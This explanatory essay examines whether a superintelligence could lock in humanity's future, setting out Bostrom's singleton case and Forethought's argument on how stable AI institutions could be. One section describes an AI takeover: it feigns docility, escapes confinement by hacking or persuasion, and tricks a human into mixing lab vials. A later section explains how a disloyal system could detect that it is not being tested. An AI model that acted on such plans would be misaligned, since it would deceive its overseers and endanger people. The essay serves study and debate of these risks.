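# Could a superintelligence that forecasts and steers the future lock in one path and end human choice?

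## What it would mean to lock in the future

If an AI system could foresee the effects of its actions better than any person, company or government, and acted on that foresight, it might over time set the world on a course that later generations could not leave. Philosophers and AI researchers call this outcome lock-in. One of the best-known versions of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Other writers reply that no one will gain such a large lead, that lock-in doesn't require a singleton, or that no world order lasts. Their disagreement is partly about AI and partly about definitions.

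### Prediction, steering and control

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best human minds at nearly all cognitive work. Many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build one, as the philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

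Prediction means assigning accurate probabilities to what will happen, including what would happen if someone took a given action. Steering means choosing actions that lead to outcomes the actor prefers. These two concepts come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, treats intelligence as whatever does these two jobs, just as an engine is whatever turns other forms of energy into motion.

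Forecasts can be scored objectively, but the scoring rule affects whether forecasters report what they believe. If a forecaster believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain and the reward is proportional to the probability placed on what then happens, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while falsely claiming to be certain of rain averages 0.80. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest forecaster, which leaves out the second term.) A reward based on the logarithm of that probability makes honesty the better strategy, because anyone who claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Forecasters who start from the same information and improve by this measure tend to converge on the same forecasts.

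Two systems that are equally good at predicting and steering the future may steer it toward different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite things. We therefore can't infer which future a system would choose from how well it predicts.

Control is more demanding than steering. It is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome reliably despite disturbances and opposition, which requires the means to act as well as foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares give the chess program Stockfish as a narrow example of steering: it drives the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception shows how steering differs from control, because Stockfish has no control over its power switch even though it controls the board.

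### Three accounts of lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". In *The Precipice* (2020), he used the idea to sort the ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. Extinction would lock in a world without humans, and an unrecoverable collapse would lock in a world without civilisation. An unrecoverable dystopia would leave civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. In an interview about the book with Andy Fitch, Ord called one version of this "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power and humanity may never get out.

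Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rejected that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) because whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it and what options they have. This is hard to judge when a society contains beings designed to dislike certain changes, such as an AI that has the power to make a change but will never want to. Under their own definition, there is notable uncertainty before a lock-in event about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards.

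They define uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Saying that an institution has a 50 percent chance of being very stable then means there is a 50 percent chance that this observer would bet heavily on its survival. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. In their view, a lock-in that lasts for millions of years matters even if it is not eternal.

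MacAskill calls this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests that changing course is impossible, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the phrase in the title. Path-dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. It is persistent if the effect can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan. MacAskill is interested in persistent effects that also make the future predictably better or worse. He treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins.

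Human extinction passes all three tests. Nobody would remain to reverse it, it rules out every future with humans in it, and it could easily have gone otherwise. But it may leave open whether another civilisation will live here. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If nothing on Earth did so, he gives a chance of around 50 percent that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that a global totalitarian regime that never ended would also be an existential catastrophe.

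The accounts differ on whether a world dictator who could still change course has locked in the future. Under Ord's test, the answer depends on who is seeking change, since it is almost impossible for the subjects but takes only a single decree from the dictator. For Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, it depends on how likely that decree is. The regime would be locked in if their well-informed observer gave the decree a 1 percent chance, but not if the chance were 50 percent. MacAskill's account doesn't need a threshold. Many futures could remain open, because the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length, but the seizure of power would still have changed how likely each future is. It makes entrenchment more likely and removes the opposing arguments that moral progress often depends on.

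Ord's own categories raise a similar problem. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, reports in *What is lock-in?* that Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia: those nobody wants, those a small group enforces on everyone else, and those their misguided inhabitants want. People in the third kind may stay there only because they want to, so "almost impossible to change" describes their situation poorly.

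Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can be stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. For example, if voters can amend a constitution but no coup or invasion can change it, the amendment procedure is locked in but the content is not. Ord's test would give the same result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an arrangement is plausibly good, and add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from getting locked in later.

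MacAskill argues that a constitution's original text can matter no matter how often people amend it. The liberal values of the American founders have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States then won the race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have steered the far future, even though they let their successors amend the Constitution.

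The definition based on uncertainty handles these cases best. It defines lock-in as an event after which the long-run outcome for some important feature of the world is much less uncertain than before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that this definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes a first guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to, because it has reflected for so long. Most people would object much more to the ruler. Showing that a future is locked in therefore does not show that anyone has lost a choice.

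*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models groups of people and AI systems that learn from one another. It defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, with loss of diversity in the group as the observable sign. This sign reflects how much people agree now, whereas the broader definition concerns the range of possible futures. Agreement is therefore an unreliable sign of lock-in in the broader sense, since a population that agrees may later change its mind and one that disagrees may still be unable to change course.

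### A fixed course can include change

Formation Research defines a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China qualifies even though some of its bricks have moved.

This works for walls, but less well when the thing settled is a pattern or a direction. MacAskill gives the example of a society confined to a cycle of boom and bust, which keeps changing but never escapes the cycle. Another example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence. Either government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, yet which one became dominant could still matter enormously. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add a case with no ruler, in which many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions and global coordination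 becomes permanently impossible, though each colony might keep changing.

Complete stagnation is the extreme case of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could choose to stagnate completely, giving up economic growth and new technology. In a less extreme case, a civilisation might keep its values fixed while its technology kept developing.

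Holden Karnofsky describes something in between in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post about the doubtful parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He sorts long-run futures into three kinds. In the first, governments fix whatever features of society they like. In the second, military competition continues and fills the galaxy with whichever beings are most ambitious, productive and aggressive. In the third, there is true dynamism, and power and ideology keep shifting in ways no one can foresee. The competitive future would be full of struggle, but its outcome would be predictable in the respects that matter, so it counts as a lock-in under the uncertainty definition.

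### Feasible and likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly make a claim about what is feasible. They argue that, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution that pursued its agenda for at least millions of years. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible, and say this deserves a probability of at least 20 percent. These estimates cover only whether such a society is possible, not whether anyone would want to create it or could get the others to agree.

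If lock-in is feasible, one argument suggests that it may also be likely, given enough time. If the chance of entering a permanently stable state is *p* in every year, the chance of having entered one after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and may need only a few years to lock in its future once it does.

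The calculation assumes that *p* does not shrink toward zero. If it halved every century from the same starting point, the total would never pass about 18 percent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a world where stable states had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself. That seems right, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, because a world that had reliably made tyranny improbable would count as partly locked in, and few people would fear such a world.

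MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes range from good to bad, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. That is a large claim about a single century, but two thirds of the variance would remain, so the future would still be far from locked into one path.

### The five links

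The argument that a superintelligence could lock in one path and end human choice joins five claims.

1. Foresight: the system predicts the long-run effects of its actions far better than anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would predict superbly, while Neil Chilson, reviewing their book in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), replies that some complex systems defeat efficient prediction by any mind.
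2. Influence: the system can turn its foresight into the results it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this too, and argue that good prediction already takes some steering, such as planning experiments; Chilson objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them.
3. Dominance: the system, or a group that commands it, gets so far ahead that it can dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could become decisive, and the economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that one AI would suddenly outgrow everyone else.
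4. Permanence: the resulting order lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold that loyal AI systems and protected copies of their goals make this feasible, whereas Hanson answers that cities, nations and software can all outlive their makers and that their values often change anyway.
5. Loss of choice: people who come later cannot alter the course. Ord's world in chains is the plainest case, but Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that competition has often decided matters that nobody chose, such as the spread of farming, and that a world government might be what finally allows humanity, or at least its leaders, to choose.

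Someone who gave each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance. But there are other routes to lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI of roughly human ability and an institution that already dominates the world, so objections to superhuman foresight barely apply to their case. The competitive future that Assadi describes has no dominant actor.

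## Bostrom's case that one agency could fix humanity's course

Bostrom built his case over more than a decade, in texts written for different purposes. The combined case is roughly that one project may develop superintelligence far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. The project, or the AI itself, would probably use that lead to set up a singleton. A singleton without rivals could shape the whole future of life that began on Earth. Its goals could be almost anything, and it would tend to keep them. Bostrom argues for most of these premises and assumes a few. The case depends most on the premise that a strong enough optimiser achieves its goals, which is the influence link of the chain.

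### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, before the book that made the idea famous, as a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens lay within reach of Earth.

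Very different societies fit this definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It need not involve a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold basically the same values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who held them as one agency. A moral code could also become a singleton. For example, a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could check that others did too, it would be in everyone else's interest to join, and the code might spread to the whole world. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules and leave the rest to those living under it, who would barely notice it.

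These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no one can safely hold back alone. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources people were racing for, and evolution towards kinds of life that nobody would want. An existing singleton could also stop one state or elite from using a technological breakthrough to take nearly everything.

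The drawback is that nobody outside a singleton could correct its mistakes. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system today falls behind its competitors. Some of its people leave, other states may intervene, foreign technology arrives, and reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as insurance, but that protection would exist only if the singleton chose to provide it.

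The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not". His main evidence is that people have organised on larger and larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also regional alliances and international institutions. He expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to encourage this trend, though he thought cryptography might make centralised control harder. This is weak evidence for a probability above one half. But the hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it has no deadline and a federal democracy or a shared moral code would make it true. It could therefore come true without taking away anyone's choices.

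Bostrom added that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. This nearly repeats the definition of a singleton, since an agency that could not prevent internal threats would not be one. It remains open whether an agency that has this ability today will still have it in a thousand years. Bostrom raises that possibility in the 2005 paper but does not argue for it.

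### From a lead to world domination

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described how one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

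The case in between is less obvious, but the leader could dominate even if its takeoff overlaps with its nearest rival's. Suppose the takeoff takes a year and the leader starts six months earlier. Each AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers do, and then three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader would become strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

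Bostrom models this as dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the optimisation power *O*, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance *R*, or how hard it is to improve. In one illustration, outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. Once the AI's own effort matches everyone else's, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. On the same curve, a rival six months behind would by then have improved less than fourfold. The result depends on improvement continuing to get easier, and Bostrom concedes that nobody knows well how recalcitrance changes as capability rises. He argues only that a modest lead can become decisive if a takeoff of this kind occurs.

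An agency that has the advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike to prevent rivals from arming. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it.

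Bostrom thinks much of what restrains people might not restrain an AI. Individuals and states usually get less from each extra unit of wealth or territory, so they seldom risk everything for more. They follow moral rules and social roles, and they can't tell how a seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators must also fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. A single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, and great technological superiority might make conquest easy. Most of these points show only that an AI could lack human restraints, since its designers might give it moral limits or modest wants. Bostrom therefore concludes only that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than past powers were.

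### From strong optimisation to getting what it wants

All of this assumes that superintelligence brings power over the world. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom describes intelligence as an optimisation process that "steers the future into a particular set of configurations". A superintelligence is such a process, extremely good at using the available means to achieve its goal. It might quickly develop technologies that would take humans a very long time, such as cures for ageing, self-replicating nanobots and the means to colonise space. These would make it extremely powerful and, "at least in some scenarios", able to achieve its goals.

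By this definition, a superintelligence makes excellent use of whatever means it has. To argue that it could control the future and not only steer it, Bostrom must also show that those means would be sufficient.

Bostrom's main argument is an analogy with our own species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet their fate depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. He attributes this to fairly minor changes in the brain since our last common ancestor, some 250,000 generations ago. If a small difference in intelligence gave one species so much power over another, a much larger one might do the same for a machine. This is evidence that intelligence and power go together, but no individual human outcompeted the chimpanzees. As Bostrom explains, human power rests on knowledge and technology that built up over many generations. He replies that a superintelligence could build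 them up much faster. How much faster depends on how far thinking can replace experiments and construction, which the analogy doesn't show.

The book also breaks power down into six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that is good enough at improving itself could acquire the rest, and a good enough strategist could manoeuvre its programmers into improving it. Forecasting appears only as one of the skills that make up strategising. Bostrom assumes in this chapter, without arguing for it separately, that a mind could forecast the effects of a plan over decades.

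Bostrom also uses different standards for superintelligence and superpowers. In a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, he compares a superintelligence with the best individual human brains. Superpowers require more than this. To have the technology research superpower, for example, a system must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that field. Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but an AI could be far better than any single scientist without being better than all other scientists and AI systems put together. He also points out that only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, so two evenly matched superintelligences would have none. The step from superintelligence to superpowers therefore assumes that one system already has a large lead.

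Bostrom also describes how a takeover might go. The AI improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, then prepares in secret while pretending to be docile. It escapes any confinement by hacking or persuasion, obtains money and computers, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. In a version he takes from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from online laboratories, and gets someone to mix the vials by paying or tricking them. The mixture forms a primitive nanotechnology that the AI can use to build more advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's power comes from its intelligence rather than its physical abilities, so one compliant helper may be enough to get it started.

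Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. That is a fair point, so refuting one scenario does little to weaken his case, but the scenario also does little to support it. The AI has a "robust plan" because Bostrom stipulates that it does, and critics doubt that such a far-reaching plan could be robust in the real world. His general conclusion, which is more careful, is that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, at least if it had no intellectual peers and humans had not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

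An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. In the book's summary of his case, Bostrom includes this premise in his point about decisive strategic advantage. Keeping it separate seems better, because someone could accept everything he writes about an AI's goals and still reject this premise.

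### How little a singleton would need

Another argument in the book requires far less intelligence but assumes a world without opponents. Bostrom imagines a singleton that is patient and alert to existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Its abilities exceed the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if it could use them to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe when it faces no intelligent opposition.

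Bostrom thinks humanity passed this threshold long ago but lacks unity and wisdom. A united and wise humanity with today's technology could postpone dangerous inventions while it improved its education and its ways of making collective decisions, then proceed one careful step at a time. It could move slowly because natural threats to its survival are small over the period it would need. He suggests that even the humans of 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, may have been past the threshold.

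If Bostrom is right, superhuman foresight matters much less once an agency has no rivals, because it can try things, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. The limits of forecasting would then make it harder for a singleton to gain power than to keep it. But the argument assumes unity and patience, which are the hardest conditions to achieve. It is also about survival and expansion, and a civilisation could spread across the galaxy while repeatedly changing its plans for what to do there.

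### Why its goals could be anything, and might stay that way

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a superintelligence would not necessarily want something worthwhile. An AI could use its skill at prediction and planning to calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible, and getting better at planning would not by itself give it a reason to stop. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

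Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal is one of his better-supported premises, partly because he defines intelligence in a way that leaves out wisdom and kindness. It doesn't establish which goals are likely. For that, he argues separately that a simple, meaningless goal is easier to program than something like human flourishing, so a developer in a hurry may choose one.

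He also argues that an agent will usually protect its final goals, because a future self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. But an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others or to satisfy their wishes about what it should want. It might also want to become a different sort of agent, or drop a goal that isn't worth the resources needed to store it. The reasons involving other agents would largely disappear for a singleton, so it would probably hold on to its goals more firmly than an AI living among equals. This supports permanence, but mainly for machines with definite goals. Bostrom notes that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

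Choosing such a machine's goals would therefore be dangerous even if the people choosing them meant well. Bostrom worries about "locking in forever the prejudices and preconceptions of the present generation". He thinks we are very likely making grave moral mistakes, as earlier generations did. Cat-burning was popular entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris, and slavery was legal in the American South only about 150 years before he wrote.

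Bostrom would rather give the AI a method for working out what to value than a finished list of values. In Yudkowsky's version of this approach, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and would act only where those wishes broadly agreed. It might then set up a democratic world government and stay out of sight, or conclude that people would want it to do nothing and shut itself down. Bostrom thinks this approach leaves room for moral growth. A few programmers would still supply the starting procedure, but it could lead to a very wide range of futures.

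### The danger of having no singleton

Bostrom also fears a world that nobody controls. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he explores futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being worth caring about. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated effort to change which traits evolution favours.

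*Superintelligence* describes how competition might stop favouring much of what makes life worth living. Young animals play partly to learn skills, but digital minds could copy skills from one another. Some of the things we enjoy, such as music and humour, may have evolved partly as signals of health or status that are hard to fake. Digital minds could instead have an auditor inspect their code or track record. Bostrom can't rule out that the things we value would remain useful, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

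Bostrom also suggested, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that at some level of technological development the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had already raised a version of this problem in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), where they warned that superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. Stopping everyone from building one could require extreme forms of surveillance and cooperation. If nothing milder would avert catastrophe, they want someone to be able to establish a singleton, impose intensive global surveillance or strictly suppress the dangerous knowledge. This could mean, they note, favouring a path of AI development that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage.

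But the same paper also warns that the first actor to build superintelligence might determine the whole future, and that automated security could let a regime rule without the support of the public or the wider elite. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives. They take this as a reason to keep power widely spread.

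Bostrom therefore treats lock-in as both a danger and a possible remedy. These positions are consistent but in strong tension, because the surveillance and unchallengeable force that could stop a doomsday device would also keep a bad singleton in power. The case for the remedy also depends on such a technology being invented and on weaker measures failing, and Bostrom assumes neither in the 2018 paper.

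The singleton hypothesis could come true even if the world enters the age of superintelligence with many powers and none has a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a second breakthrough could turn a lead of a few days into a decisive one, though he notes that equally fast espionage could cancel the effect. A single power could also emerge through the growth of organisations whose digital workers are completely loyal and so never need watching. Or rival states might agree to create an agency strong enough to enforce treaties against any of them, which would in effect be a singleton.

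### Has his view changed?

Bostrom now expects superintelligence sooner than he did in 2009, when he wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent. On his website, he now describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". His recent work also has a different emphasis. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more corporations build AGI under a framework set by government, with shareholders from around the world. He calls this "basically the status quo" and does not claim to be strongly convinced that it is the best option.

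The open global investment proposal would spread ownership widely, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent one corporation from gaining a decisive lead. The LessWrong post *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that some versions involve many corporations and others only one. If a single corporation pulled far ahead, it might hold most of the power even if millions of shareholders received its profits.

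In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. In his simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Fuller versions of the model often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström, who had praised Bostrom's 2014 book, calls the new position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent.

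The 97 percent figure counts only people who are already alive, while lock-in matters mostly because of those who come later, so the figure doesn't show that Bostrom has changed his mind about lock-in. In his introduction to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover the wider perspective too but left it for future work, which "might never get done". He does list, among the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, that it could steer or stabilise developments that might otherwise derail our future, much as he had earlier hoped a good singleton would. Neither recent paper is mainly about whether a singleton will form, so they are weak evidence that he has abandoned his 2005 estimate. Bostrom also warns against inferring his overall view from any single paper, since many of them only trace what would follow from particular assumptions.

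## What would make such an order permanent

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a singleton might be stable forever but did not explain how. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to do so in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would let people build an institution that holds to almost any goal they choose. This wouldn't require superintelligence, and they suspect that even AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

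Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument depends on five conditions. The institution's goals must survive as data, and its AI systems must be loyal to those goals and stay loyal. The institution must also survive natural disasters, and it must begin with a dominant position that it can defend. They don't claim that this would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since developing AI that is stable enough might take much longer.

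### Storing a goal without loss

Written rules preserve only a small part of what their writers thought. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world through it, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds, which could answer such questions. One way would be to emulate a human brain in detail on a computer. If that proves too hard, an AI could discuss the goal and its difficult cases at length with the institution's founders, and keep enough data about them to predict what they would have said about other cases.

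The goal might be to make all decisions democratically, to honour a particular religion, or to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. A few goals don't fit the scheme, such as values that rule out being locked in.

The simplest way to protect the stored data is redundancy. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, and the chance of that is

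3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three must be wrong:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 0.001 percent. Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority roughly thirty times less likely.

Over long periods, someone or something must also compare the copies and repair the bad ones. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of going wrong every year, and the system made repairs once a year, five copies of a single bit would preserve it for about 100,000 years on average. Eleven copies would have a 0.04 percent chance of losing it within a million years. A mind contains far more than one bit, but 33 copies of each bit would protect a million billion bits at least as well. Ordinary hardware is much more reliable than this example assumes.

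Error-correcting codes achieve the same thing with less storage by adding check bits instead of repeating the whole message. Each check bit is calculated from several bits of the data, and the pattern of failed checks shows which bits need repair. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, implies that a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as you like, if the proportion is large enough for the amount of noise and the message is long enough.

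An AI must also compute, and one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. To guard against this, it can divide the calculation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. If the calculation has *w* steps, the chance of error at each step must be well below 1/*w*. That chance falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so the repetitions need to grow only in proportion to log *w*, and the total amount of computation grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*. A calculation of a trillion trillion steps would need only about twice as many repetitions per step as one of a trillion steps.

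All of this assumes that errors affect each copy independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would spread its copies around the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy the record.

Formation Research agrees, and contrasts such a system with North Korea, where each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and competence. It suggests that people who want to prevent a bad lock-in might attack the error correction, for example by adding random noise to the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But the noise would probably make the AI worse at everything else too.

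Distance doesn't protect the copies from a flaw they all share. If a single software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting every copy, adding more copies can't reduce the chance of a wrong majority below 0.1 percent. This problem is manageable for stored data, but it is more serious when the copies are AI systems voting on what a goal means, because one misleading argument might persuade them all.

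### Making AI systems loyal

A stored goal has no effect until someone acts on it. Human officials may serve a ruler's goal, but they also want to survive, gain status and look after their families, so no ruler can fully rely on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems could be more single-minded. An institution could also test the AI systems in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read their internal reasoning.

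An aligned system here means one that pursues the institution's goal competently and whose failures are accidents rather than attempts to undermine the institution. Accidents alone would be unlikely to bring the institution down, because it would keep spare copies of everything it needs.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this kind of loyalty. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in poses an easier alignment problem than the one AI developers usually worry about, which is controlling systems much more intelligent than themselves. This institution could run on human-level AI. Developers also have competitors, so a safe method that makes their AI slow or expensive may be useless to them. A dominant institution could ban rival systems and spend years studying one design.

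The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly either. An AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some unusual cases as long as it stopped flagrant violations. Founders might also prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to a long line of human heirs, because the AI would never have to hand over power again, while each heir would differ a little from the last.

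The point about competitors applies only to an institution that is already dominant. A group still fighting for power would have to use whatever AI kept it ahead, even if that AI wasn't loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if AGI spreads widely before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They expect that misaligned AI systems would then probably rule the world, so failing to align AI wouldn't necessarily leave the future open.

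Human-level AI would also make loyalty easier to check. Testers as capable as the system they are testing can spot and remove any clue that would reveal the test. But testers can't fake every situation. For example, nobody may be able to find the prime factors of a certain huge number, although anyone who saw them could check them by multiplying. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw those factors, which would prove that it was not in a test.

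Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could closely supervise the system whenever it faced a situation its testers could not have created, or could look for disloyal intentions in the system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could eventually build AGI transparent enough to inspect in this way.

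### Keeping them loyal

People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, come under social pressure or hear a new argument. Developers might be able to leave most of these causes out of an AI, but it would still need to learn, and learning would change it. Error correction would not prevent this, because it only ensures that the program runs correctly.

Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that an AI's values may be too, rather than being stored separately where learning can't change them. New experience could then shift those values. Goals also depend on concepts, which may change as the AI learns more. For instance, an AI whose goal is to protect people would have to decide whether a digital copy of someone counts as a person.

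Their main safeguard is to consult an unchanged early version of the AI. When the institution faced a new kind of problem or an important decision, it would start up this version, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. The institution could brief several copies differently and let them discuss the matter, so that no single briefing decided the answer. Systems doing everyday work would aim to do what this slower process would recommend, and the institution would often reset them to a tested state.

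A majority vote among independent systems with slightly different histories would cancel most random drift, as long as the systems changed in different directions. It wouldn't help if they all changed in the same direction, as they might after encountering the same persuasive argument.

As a last resort, an institution could forbid some kinds of philosophy that might change the AI's views and, at the extreme, halt technological and social change altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would do this. An institution that stopped developing technology too early could also shorten its own life, because it could never leave the Earth.

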